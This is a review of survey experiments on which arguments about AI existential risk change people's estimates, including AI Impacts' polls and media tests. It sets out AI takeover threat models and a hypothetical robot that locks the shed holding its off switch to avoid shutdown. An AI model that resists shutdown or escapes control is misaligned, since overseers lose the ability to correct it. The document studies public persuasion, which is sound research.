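# Which arguments about machine goals change people's minds

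## The arguments, the audiences and how a change of mind is measured

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. Estimates of its likelihood vary enormously among both experts and the public. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and business leaders signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as Kestin and Soares (2026) recount in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

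The statement gave no reasons. The reasons come from a handful of arguments about what AI systems would do, or what people would do with them. Researchers have begun showing people these arguments and measuring whether their beliefs change. Measurement matters because intuition is a poor guide to what persuades people. The political scientist Joshua Kalla and colleagues asked campaign professionals and members of the public to predict which of 172 political messages would sway voters, and the professionals did no better than the public, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

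### The arguments

In 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published a convenient list called *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. It gives each argument in short steps, followed by objections.

The misalignment argument holds that a capable AI may pursue goals that conflict with human interests without anyone intending it. In the AI Impacts version, people will build highly competent systems that pursue goals on their own, but will fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare. The systems' competence will give them the power to achieve their goals, and they will steer the future against human interests. Critics reply that AI may not tend towards harmful goals, and that competence is only one form of power. They add that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, which have not ended humanity. A similar argument compares AI to a second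 species that would dominate humans as humans dominate other animals. One objection is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them.

The self-preservation argument is narrower. It concerns the off switch, and runs as follows:

1. An AI system has a goal and makes plans to reach it.
2. Its plans take account of what may happen to the system itself, including shutdown.
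3. Once off, the system can do nothing more towards the goal.
4. Plans in which it stays on therefore reach the goal more often than plans in which it does not.
5. A system that selects the plans most likely to succeed will tend to select ones that keep it running, almost whatever the goal is.

A gardening robot has the single goal of keeping some tomato plants watered through August. Its owner intends to switch it off on the 10th, and nobody else will water the plants. A plan that includes locking the shed where the switch is will score better than one that leaves the shed open. The robot needs neither an instruction to survive nor a fear of death to choose the first plan, and it would also lock the shed if its goal were to keep the lawn short. This pattern is called instrumental convergence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes it as the prediction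 that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals. Gaining resources is another standard example. The argument doesn't apply to a robot that plans only the next watering, which has no use for a locked shed, or to one whose goal includes stopping whenever the owner says so.

The misuse argument is that people will use AI to do great harm on purpose. AI Impacts splits it into two arguments. The first, "catastrophic tools", is that AI speeds up the development of other dangerous technologies and puts them within reach of more people. The usual reply is that a technology can exist without anyone deploying it, and that weapons capable of extinction may not be feasible soon. The second, "human non-alignment", is that people who agree on what is good in today's world might, with vastly more power, choose futures that most others would find catastrophic. The main objection is that this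 worry applies to anything that empowers people.

Some arguments don't depend on a rebellious machine or a malicious person. Competition can push well-meaning companies or countries into risks that none of them wants, as with nuclear weapons in the twentieth century, and AI may intensify this competition. A related argument is that people need time to make real choices, and if events move fast enough, they can no longer make them. But AI may also speed up the ways people take part in decisions.

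The last argument is the appeal to expert opinion, which describes no mechanism. It rests on the fact that the typical researcher or forecaster gives extinction or something like it a chance well above zero. AI Impacts puts the medians of the relevant groups at roughly 0.4% to 5%, and an AI Impacts wiki page gives 5% to 10% for machine-learning researchers, depending on how the question is framed. The obvious objection is that none of these groups has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. People who accept this argument do so because they trust the experts, so its quality should be judged by a different standard from that of the other arguments.

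Several of the arguments describe the same route to the same catastrophe in different terms, as AI Impacts itself notes. When one argument proves more persuasive than another in an experiment, the experiment may have compared two wordings of a single idea.

### The audiences

Researchers have mostly studied four audiences: the general public, machine-learning researchers, forecasters, and people who choose to attend a talk or debate. Samples of the general public are usually paid respondents on online survey platforms, sometimes weighted to resemble the population. The forecasters include superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate predictions of near-term world events. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the danger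 from AI.

These groups start far apart. A 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. In another study, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked American adults about extinction before 2100 and got a median of about 15%. At the Harvard book talk that Kestin and Soares studied, the median attendee chose a band of 40% to 60% before the talk, but these were people who had chosen to hear about extinction, so they don't represent any wider group. The questions also differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The starting point matters because an audience near 50% can move a long way in either direction, while one below 1% has almost no room to move down.

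### Four outcomes that people confuse

A reader can reasonably find an argument compelling without becoming more confident in its conclusion. They may think the argument excellent but keep the same estimate because they accepted it years ago. Another reader may find it fairly good but weaker than expected, and lower their estimate. In the poll behind AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, some early participants lowered their probabilities after calling an argument fairly compelling.

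Even if the readers who rate a text highly are also the ones whose beliefs move most, the text with the highest average rating is not necessarily the most persuasive. Trusting readers may rate every text highly and change their beliefs after reading any of them, which would produce the correlation regardless of which text is most persuasive.

Support for a policy is a third, separate measure. Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults in April 2023 and estimated that 51% would support a pause on certain kinds of AI research and that 70% wanted a federal regulator for AI. Only 22% thought extinction from AI within 50 years was at least moderately likely, and 72% worried a little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects. Many people evidently back restrictions for reasons other than extinction. Those who thought extinction more likely were also more likely to support the pause,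 but the link with support for a regulator was not robust.

Giving money, writing to a legislator or changing careers takes more commitment than answering a survey, and few studies of persuasion can observe such actions. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compared 22 kinds of message variation across 317 studies and found that messages' relative effectiveness was strikingly similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. A text that changes attitudes more than another will therefore probably change behaviour more too. This finding is about how messages rank, so it doesn't show how many of the people who change an answer go on to act.

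### Why p(doom) is an awkward measure

Many of the studies rely on p(doom), a person's stated probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. The questions used to measure it differ, so the term does not always refer to the same quantity.

| Source | Outcome in the question | Condition or time limit | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Extinction or substantial disempowerment | If humanity develops very advanced AI; no date | Text box, slider or bands |
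| Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Any number |
| Kestin and Soares | The same | Companies proceed largely unimpeded; no date | Seven bands |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Extinction | Within 10 years; within 50 years | Verbal scale |

The differences in each column affect the answers. In Rethink Priorities' polling, 9% of people thought extinction at least moderately likely when asked about the next 10 years, compared with 22% when asked about the next 50. The polling company YouGov set no time limit, and 44% of its respondents called extinction from AI somewhat or very likely. YouGov also asked how "concerned" people were that AI might end the human race, which some may have read as a question about how likely that was and others as one about how bad it would be. The Harvard survey acknowledges that its "unimpeded"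 clause may have pushed answers up. People also give different numbers when they answer with a slider than with a set of buttons.

Giving people a list of possible answers also affects what they say. In a 2024 survey of 1,452 British adults, Rethink Priorities asked for three likely causes of human extinction without offering a list, and estimated that 9% of the population would name AI. When YouGov included AI in a list, about 17% picked it.

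*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes a deeper difficulty that better wording would not remove. If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, a fair guess at the probability of rolling a star is 1/3, the share of the sides you have seen that have one. The strength of your evidence for a star is 1/6, because you know of only one such side among the six. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might have stars too. A single probability mixes the chance involved in the roll with your ignorance of the unseen sides. Lohn argues that most of the uncertainty about AI is ignorance.

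Lohn's remedy is to split a person's view into three parts that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance. The implied probability is C/(C + N). A person with C = 0.25 and N = 0.75 claims to know everything relevant, while a person with C = 0.001 and N = 0.003 admits to almost total ignorance, yet both arrive at 25%. In one study, a worried group put the probability at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that the two groups could in principle have had the same C and differed only in N and ignorance.

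A hypothetical person with C = 0.05 and N = 0.45 has a p(doom) of 10%. An argument that only weakens the reassuring evidence, cutting N to 0.15, raises that figure to 25% without adding anything to the case for catastrophe. If a survey records only the probability, researchers cannot tell this change from one caused by a new reason for alarm. Lohn concedes that the three-part answer still attempts to quantify the unknowable, and it may turn out less accurate than an ordinary probability.

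### How the studies are designed

In the simplest design, a before-and-after study, researchers ask a question, present the material and ask again, as Kestin and Soares did at Harvard. Without a comparison group, such a study cannot show that the material caused the change. People also change their answers because they reconsider when asked twice, misremember their first answer or say what the occasion seems to require.

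A survey experiment deals with this by randomly assigning some respondents to see the argument and others to see something else. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in politics, temperament and even traits nobody measured, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must come from what they were shown.

Suppose an audience hears a talk on AI risk, and its average p(doom) rises from 50% to 57%. In a comparison group, randomly assigned to a talk on another subject, the average rises from 50% to 55%. The first group would have risen 5 points anyway, so the estimated effect of the AI talk is (57 − 50) − (55 − 50) = 2 points. Even that difference could be due to chance. With 90 people in each group and a standard deviation of 15 points in individual changes, the margin of error on the difference is more than 4 points either way. Reliably detecting a true effect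 of 2 points would take nearly 900 people per group.

Researchers often combine random assignment with a question beforehand, because accounting for each person's first answer removes a lot of noise. To detect a modest effect (a fifth of the usual spread in answers), a study that asks only afterwards needs about 1,000 respondents, while one that asks twice needs roughly 200 to 600. Researchers feared that asking twice would distort the result by making people stick to their first answer or by revealing the study's purpose. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) tested this in six experiments with 13,163 US adults, reported in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*. Asking twice shrank the measured effects only slightly, and they judged the gain in precision worth it.

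The text shown to the comparison group also matters. A control argument is an irrelevant or neutral text used to measure how far answers move for reasons other than the argument. AI Impacts introduced its control just as it introduced the real arguments, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but the text said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

Answers can also change because respondents guess what the researchers want, which is called a demand effect. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 results from 52 studies that deliberately varied cues about the hypothesis. On average the cues pushed answers towards the hypothesis by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the effect in a new study could range from a large push towards it to a moderate push away. Online surveys seem less vulnerable.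 Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, told some of their more than 12,000 respondents what the hypothesis was, and on average the results did not change, even when respondents could earn money by answering in line with it. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, also conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. But online respondents never meet the researcher, whereas a lecture audience has just spent an hour with the speaker, and Soares, who gave the Harvard talk, is also an author of the study. The polling was anonymous, which the authors say reduces the social pressure without eliminating it.

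### Five checks on whether good arguments do the work

Bad arguments can change people's minds too. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, a 2026 paper, shows that chatbots can talk people into dubious beliefs as well as out of them. Five checks help separate an argument's quality from its effects.

One check is to compare a real argument with an irrelevant one. If a paragraph about music changes people's views as much as a paragraph about misaligned goals, the argument's content has no effect. Passing this check doesn't prove that the reasoning persuaded people, since a frightening text may change more minds than a dull one through fear alone.

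A second check is whether the effect persists when readers also see counterarguments. In its first round, AI Impacts printed objections under each argument, and participants lowered their probabilities more often than they raised them. This doesn't necessarily discredit the arguments, because a sensible objection should move a sensible reader somewhat. It would be more worrying if weak objections lowered probabilities as much as strong ones, and testing that requires varying the quality of the objections too.

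Stronger arguments should also move people more than weaker ones, and someone other than the respondents should judge their strength. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two experiments with 2,193 US adults in which an AI chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory that the participant believed. They removed possible causes of the effect one at a time: they halved the length of the replies, told participants that the AI meant to persuade them, and replaced the conversation with a single message. The effect held up each time. It shrank substantially only when they instructed the AI to argue without facts or reasoning. A control group chatted about something else, such as cats and dogs, to rule out the tendency of extreme answers to drift back towards the middle when people are asked again. The same method would suit arguments about AI, although with conspiracy theories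 there is usually a known answer, which makes them easier to study.

If an argument changes only newcomers' minds, it may persuade them because they don't know the subject well. It may equally be sound, and informed people may have taken it into account long ago. People with technical jobs don't necessarily know the argument, since only 21% of the 111 AI experts in Field's survey had heard of instrumental convergence. The most telling evidence comes from informed people who meet a consideration that is new to them.

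The final check is whether the change lasts. The effect of a scare or the mood of a room can fade within a week, but a reason that someone has understood should stay with them. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that evidence-based conversations with an AI durably lowered belief in conspiracy theories. False beliefs can also last, so persistence means little without the other checks. Both Harvard surveys took place on the same evening, so they don't show what the audience believed a month later.

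## Eleven arguments shown to 500 Americans

While Katja Grace and Nathan Young of AI Impacts were writing up their list of arguments in 2024, they wondered whether the ones they found weakest would also fail with the public. They ran a quick survey, and the results confused them so much that they went on to run four rounds. AI Impacts recruited about 570 Americans through Positly, an online survey service, including 500 for the main round.

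Each participant went through the same steps:

1. They gave their p(doom), here the chance that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, will cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered.
2. They read one of eleven short texts: ten arguments and a control.
3. They answered whether they understood the text and what they thought of it.
4. They rated how compelling it was, from 1 to 5.
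5. They gave their p(doom) again and could add comments.

AI Impacts has a stake in the subject. It has received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders that promote effective altruism, a philanthropic movement known for worrying about AI. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some AI researchers said that an AI Impacts survey of their field leaned towards alarm. But the most awkward results of the public polls go against that interest. Grace published them with a warning that the work was small and scrappy, without careful analysis or error checking.

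### What the participants read

The table lists each of the eleven texts with one objection to it from the list, and shows roughly how well the text raised p(doom) in the main round. Participants in that round did not see the objections.

| Text | Claim | Objection | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | People who agree on what is good today may, with far more power, choose futures that others find catastrophic | Human values may prove similar after enough reflection | Top three |
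| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up other dangerous technologies and gives more people access to them | Developing a technology does not make its use likely | Top three |
| Loss of control via speed | Events will move too fast for people to make real choices | AI may not bring such rapid change | Top three |
| Second species | Humans dominate animals through superior abilities, so a superior AI will dominate humans | Powerful countries control weaker ones without wiping them out | Middle three |
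| Competent non-aligned agents | Highly capable AI systems will pursue goals at odds with human welfare | Competence may not beat every other form of power | Middle three |
| Loss of control via inferiority | AI will make better decisions than people, who will hand most decisions over and lose control of the future | People already use software far better than themselves without losing power | Middle three |
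| Powerful black boxes | Developers do not understand how AI systems work inside, which makes unwanted effects more likely | People have long used biological products they did not understand | Bottom five |
| Large impacts | AI will affect society enormously, and large impacts tend to bring large risks | Electricity has large impacts too, and nobody calls power companies an existential risk | Bottom five |
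| Multi-agent dynamics | Competition can produce results that nobody wants, and AI will intensify it | AI's effect on competition is unclear | Bottom five |
| Control | AI may contribute substantially to music production | – | Third from last |
| Expert opinion | Typical experts and forecasters put a substantial chance, such as 5%, on extinction or something like it | None of these groups has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead | Last |

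The wiki version of AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* illustrates some of the less familiar arguments. For loss of control via inferiority, it uses the coronation of Henry VI. A child king has official power but finds it hard to act in his own interests, because his advisers are so much more competent. People surrounded by advanced AI systems might be in a similar position. For human non-alignment, the example is a utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian who agree on policy today. With unlimited power, each might create a future that the other two would see as a radical loss: the utilitarian might fill the world with efficient pleasure-producing machines, the deep ecologist might return it to nature, and the Christian might build magnificent churches.

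The polls tested the misalignment argument, under the name "competent non-aligned agents", but not the self-preservation argument, because none of the eleven texts was about the off switch.

### A small average made of larger moves

In the main round, 65% of participants gave the same p(doom) before and after reading, 20% raised it, and 15% lowered it. Among those who read a real argument, the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Overall, the average answer was 24% and the median was 11%.

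An average change of this size can hide much larger individual changes. Suppose 100 people read an argument, and 65 keep their answer, 20 go up by 15 points and 15 go down by 11. The net gain is 135 points (300 up minus 165 down), or 1.35 per person. The average would be the same if nine people went up by 15 points and the other 91 kept their answer. A campaigner would want to know which had happened, because in the first case the argument put off nearly as many people as it won over.

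Luck could also explain why more people went up than down. In a group of 500, 20% and 15% are about 100 and 75 people. If each of those 175 people had tossed a coin to decide whether to go up or down, a gap at least that wide would appear about 7% of the time. The result is therefore some, but not strong, evidence of an upward effect.

### Text boxes, sliders and buttons

Participants gave their probabilities by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their answers much more often, in both directions. AI Impacts's explanation is that it is hard to select the same number again if you don't remember it. Someone who first stopped at 37% may stop at 41% the second time without having changed their mind.

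Grace was more surprised that people changed their answers about as often with buttons as with a text box. Each button covered a wide range, so a person whose estimate went from 8% to 20% would press the same one twice. To calculate averages, AI Impacts treated each range as something like its geometric mean, the square root of the product of its two ends, so the 1–5% button counts as about 2% and the 5–25% button as about 11%. This exaggerates small changes across a boundary. A change from 4.9% to 5.1% appears in the results as a rise of 9 points. The overall median of 11% may itself be the converted value of the 5–25% button.

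People also gave substantially lower answers with buttons before they had read any argument. According to Young, the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" brought low probabilities to mind and made them seem socially acceptable. The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it asked members of the public about the risk of human extinction in general. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. Readers of the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about whether the odds format or the very unlikely events given as examples had lowered the answers. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, which expected experts and superforecasters to be less susceptible to it.

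A person who would say 5% on one form and almost zero on another probably has no settled number in mind. A change of a point or two is much smaller than the effect of the form. The formats also make the arguments harder to compare, because an argument would seem to change more minds in both directions if more of its readers happened to use the slider.

### The ranking, and how much of it is chance

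The arguments that raised p(doom) most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control: people with too much power, people with dangerous tools, and events moving too fast. The three about dangerous new agents came next. Both versions of the misuse argument raised p(doom) more than the misalignment argument did. That seems plausible, since everyone knows of people who have used technology to do harm, while to accept the misalignment argument a reader has to believe that a machine will have goals. Ratings of how compelling each text was were only loosely related to the changes in p(doom).

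Each argument had only about 45 readers. If they changed their answers at the same rate as the whole sample, only about 16 of them did so. One participant in the polls rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their p(doom) from 26% to 0%, commenting that most people feel AI is heading in a good direction. In a group of 45, that one answer lowers the average by almost 0.6 percentage points, nearly half the average effect of the ten arguments.

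The invented example gives a rough idea of the noise. The changes in it have a standard deviation of about 7.8 points. An average over 45 people would then typically be off by 7.8/√45, or about 1.2 points, through chance alone. Two consequences follow:

- Two arguments chosen in advance would have to differ by more than 3.2 points before the difference passed the usual test for chance.
- If all eleven texts had exactly the same effect, the best and the worst would still end up about 3.7 points apart on average.

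Both figures would nearly double if the standard deviation were 15 points, which could easily happen with sliders. Since the average effect was only 1.3 points, the polls were much too small to establish that one argument had a larger effect than another.

A much larger experiment had the same problem. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander assigned about 3,000 of his readers one of five essays, based on the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI is dangerous, and the fifth, about whether we live in a simulation, served as a placebo. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that readers' concern about AI risk rose by half a point on a ten-point scale, and that about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. The AI essays raised concern significantly more than the placebo did. They did not differ significantly from one another, although each had roughly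 600 readers, more than the whole of AI Impacts' main round. Some of the rise may have been politeness, because the participants read Alexander's blog regularly and one of the essays was his. But he had removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written their essay.

One result suggests that the AI Impacts ranking isn't pure noise. Grace and Young thought four of the texts were the weakest: black boxes, large impacts, multi-agent dynamics and the control. All four finished in the bottom five, which would happen only once in 66 times if the order were random (5 of the 330 possible sets of four places). This would be stronger evidence if Grace and Young had recorded their judgement before seeing the results, but they don't report doing so. It is still the best evidence in the polls that better arguments moved people more, assuming Grace and Young can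 tell which arguments are better.

### Why expert opinion came last

Grace found it interesting that expert opinion did worst, since people constantly use it in public to justify concern about extinction. One reader of the AI Impacts post pointed out that the argument gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, and that many participants had already given a higher number. The reader suspected that people first state a p(doom) above what they really believe, then shift it towards 5%.

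Someone who starts at 24% and moves a tenth of the way towards 5% drops by 1.9 points, more than enough to cancel the average gain from the other arguments. Someone who starts at 2% should go up instead, so comparing people who started high with people who started low could test the explanation. A new experiment could also test it by quoting 1% to some readers and 30% to others.

If the explanation is right, "worst" is misleading. A person who says 24%, learns that specialists typically say 5% and comes down to 20% has moved toward the experts' view, as an appeal to expert opinion is meant to make people do. The text may have been quite persuasive about what experts think. It came last because Grace and Young ranked the texts by how far they raised readers' answers, and this one gave most readers a reason to lower theirs. Another reader of AI Impacts made the related complaint about the list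 that a figure of 5% supports the claim that catastrophe is possible, not that it is likely.

The figure matches the median answer in AI Impacts' own survey of researchers, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Each researcher received one of three similar questions about extinction. The list on AI Impacts' blog gives a range of 0.4% to 5%, which would presumably lower answers further.

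The public now hears much higher numbers. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher's resignation post set off an online panic, and millions of people learned that leading AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). A quoted 20% would hardly lower an average of 24%, and it would raise the estimate of a person at the 2024 median of 11%. The same argument might therefore work much better today with a different number. The audience has probably changed too. Even before the panic, 27% of 3,008 registered voters called human extinction from AI likely, although only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

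### The argument about music

The control text about music gives no reason to expect extinction, but participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. It ranked third from last at raising p(doom), ahead of two real arguments.

Grace called this a bit of a blow to the idea that arguments are more compelling than random noise and that the public can recognise this. The compellingness ratings are the strongest evidence against that idea. All eleven averages fell between 2 and 3 on the five-point scale. With 45 people behind each average, sampling error is too small to explain why the control wasn't at the very bottom, where an irrelevant text should be. Some participants may have rated the control as an argument that AI will contribute to music, and it is a good one, because the survey asked how compelling the argument was without specifying what it was an argument for. It would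 have been better to ask, "How much does this text make extinction more likely, in your view?"

Changes in p(doom) don't have this ambiguity, and the control did do poorly on that measure, as it should have. But a text placed at random among eleven has a 27% chance of landing in the bottom three, so the result doesn't show whether the public can tell a relevant argument from an irrelevant one.

The average rise of 1.3 points covers only the ten real arguments, and some of it may come from being asked twice about human extinction or from an introduction that announces a threat to humanity. The control group, who read about music, were also asked twice and saw that introduction. The change in their answers would show how much of the rise to discount, but 45 people are too few to measure it to within a point. To measure it more precisely, a new poll would need to give the control to hundreds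 of people, even if that meant testing fewer arguments.

### What happened when readers saw the objections

In the first round, participants saw the objections as well as the arguments. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. AI Impacts left the objections out of the second and fourth rounds, and answers went up overall in those rounds.

Forty people is a tiny sample, but this result is less likely to be due to chance than the rise in the main round. If the 28 people who changed their answer had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split as lopsided as 21 to 7 would come up about once in 80 times. The comparison between rounds is weaker evidence because Grace and Young didn't randomly assign people within one round to see the objections or not, so another difference between the rounds may have contributed. People in the first round also changed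 their answers twice as often, 70% against 35% in the main round.

If the objections were the cause, participants may have found them stronger than the arguments, or they may have taken the mere presence of objections as a sign that the matter was in dispute. A few of the objections should carry little weight. One reply to the large-impacts argument, for example, is that even minor changes can have large effects, so perhaps we should never leave the house. If that objection lowered p(doom) as much as the one about powerful and weak countries, readers would be responding to the presence of objections rather than their content. The whole round had only 40 participants, too few to tell.

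The order may matter too. The objections came last and nobody answered them, whereas at the Harvard talk the speaker could respond when the moderator raised objections. One reader on AI Impacts, embarrassed that a list of objections could reverse the result so dramatically, suggested printing a reply after each one. The reader admitted that replies might just flip the result back. But they might instead cancel the effect of merely seeing an objection, and leave people with a fuller understanding of the argument than if the objections were hidden. An experiment could settle this by randomly giving people the argument alone, the argument with an objection, or the argument with an objection and a reply. It would need a few hundred people in each group, many times the number who saw the objections in 2024.

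## News articles and videos about human extinction

The AI Impacts polls used short texts, but most people encounter the idea of extinction from AI in a news article or video, which takes several minutes to read or watch, has a familiar logo and often features a well-known expert. Alexia Georgiadis ran early tests of such material for the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to reduce existential risk by informing the public, and reported them in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (2023). The Observatory has a stake in the results because it places such articles in newspapers and magazines.

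### Before and after a single article or video

Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, an online survey platform. She ran ten surveys with 50 people in each, and everyone in a survey saw the same item. The items included a video about Elon Musk's warnings, another by the YouTuber PewDiePie, a CNN report, a 500-word explainer from Vox and two articles from the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

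Participants answered two questions before and after seeing a news article or video. The first asked them to rank the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century. Georgiadis counted people as more aware if they added AI to their ranking or moved it higher. On average, 40% became more aware, with a range of 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. The second question asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century. The average answer rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, an increase of 6.8 percentage points, which is about five times the rise in AI Impacts' main round.

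The 40% result is the weaker of the two. Someone who has just watched a video about AI wiping out humanity could write "AI" in a list of possible causes a minute later because it is on their mind, without having changed any belief. Georgiadis also recorded people who moved AI down the list as showing no effect, so the count included movement in only one direction. One reader of the study called this choice incomplete.

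The average probability doesn't have this flaw, because people who lower their answers pull it down. But there was no comparison group, so part of the 6.8 points may come from politeness, or from people using the material as a hint about a sensible number.

Georgiadis did not follow up with participants to see whether the effect lasted. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but that research was not about these articles or these people. The Observatory later estimated that its media work had changed about 1.8 million minds. That estimate depends on survey answers of this kind, combined mostly with circulation figures.

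### Video, length and trust in the outlet

Videos raised people's estimates of the probability of extinction by 4.8 points more than articles did, a difference too large to put down to chance. The format may not be the cause, because the videos had different speakers and made different arguments. Estimates rose by 4.3 points more among women than among men, and by 3 points more among people with a bachelor's degree than among those without one.

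The CNN video did especially well. One reader of the study attributed this to the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose warning gave the video its headline. Another reader pointed out that the results for a CNBC article mostly about Hawking were unremarkable, and that most of the CNN video was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who speaks very fluently. Hawking's reputation therefore can't be the whole explanation.

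In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again with 50 people per item. It added a question about how concerned people were, on a scale from 0 to 10, and asked whether they trusted the outlet.

| Item | Added AI or moved it up | Rise in average probability (points) | Rise in concern | Trust the outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on how to stop AI going rogue | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 | over 80% |
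| CNN, interview with the AI researcher Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 | over 80% |
| CNBC, interview with the psychologist Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 | over 80% |
| Time, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 | over 80% |
| Time, article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 | 1.3 | over 80% |
| Fox News, article on a warning by an AI "godfather" | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 | 55% |
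| Fox News, video of a White House response | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 | 62% |

The Observatory concluded that reputable outlets persuade more. On the first measure, when the groups are combined, the gap between Fox News and the other outlets is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the outlets' items differed in more than how much people trusted the source. One of the two Fox items showed the White House responding to concerns about AI, rather than an expert explaining why AI might kill everyone. A reader also warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. In a more conservative group, Fox News might have been the most persuasive. A fair test would show everyone the same article and randomly vary the logo at the top.

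The Fox video's 8-point rise doesn't fit the pattern. The median answer barely moved, so a few people must have changed their answers by a lot. The Observatory suggests these were the people who trust Fox. Careless respondents could also explain the rise, since the average goes up by 8 points if four people in a group of 50 jump from 0% to 100%.

The two Time articles allow a better comparison because trust in the outlet can't explain a difference between them. Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, wrote that the only way to deal with the threat was to shut AI development down. His article raised the average by 11 points, compared with about 4 points for the one by Barten and Yampolskiy. Barten is the Observatory's director, so the result did not favour the organisation that published it. The gap could still be due to chance. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20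 points, two equally persuasive articles would end up at least 7 points apart about 8% of the time, and this is only one of 21 possible pairs.

Longer articles also tended to do better, and longer videos slightly better. This could be because longer articles have room for more reasoning, or because readers spend more time on the subject. There were exceptions, such as the Washington Post article in the first study, which was about as long as the one from Salon but did much worse.

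The same participants said whether AI companies should pause the training of systems more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*, the Observatory's second write-up of the April surveys, reports that "yes" answers rose from 24% to 39%. Support for a pause imposed by the government rose from 22% to 35%. Fox News was again the exception, with a fall in "yes" answers. Support for a company pause was highest afterwards, at 54%, among people who had watched Russell or Marcus in interviews explicitly about why a pause was needed. Yudkowsky's article raised participants' estimates of the probability of extinction the most, but it did not produce the most support for a pause. People seem to have adopted the specific recommendation they heard.

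When asked whether the sample was too small, the Existential Risk Observatory replied that a few hundred people are plenty when the change is large. That is enough people to make chance an unlikely explanation for a large change, but the study had no comparison group, and a larger sample would not have made up for that.

### A fearful article and a hopeful one

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of four groups. Three groups each read a different article, and the fourth served as a control. She summarised the study in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* (2024). All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors misused them or because the systems got out of control. The fearful article discussed only the risks, the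 hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of the fearful article's readers rated the existential risk from AI at 7, compared with 2% of the control group. With about 300 people per group, that is roughly 27 people compared with 6, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. Readers of the fearful article were also a third as likely as the control group to choose 1. However, readers found the fearful article less credible.

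The articles ranked differently on policy. Roniger found that all three raised support, relative to the control group, for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article raised support the most, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause. Both the fearful and the hopeful article made people somewhat more likely to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about the risks.

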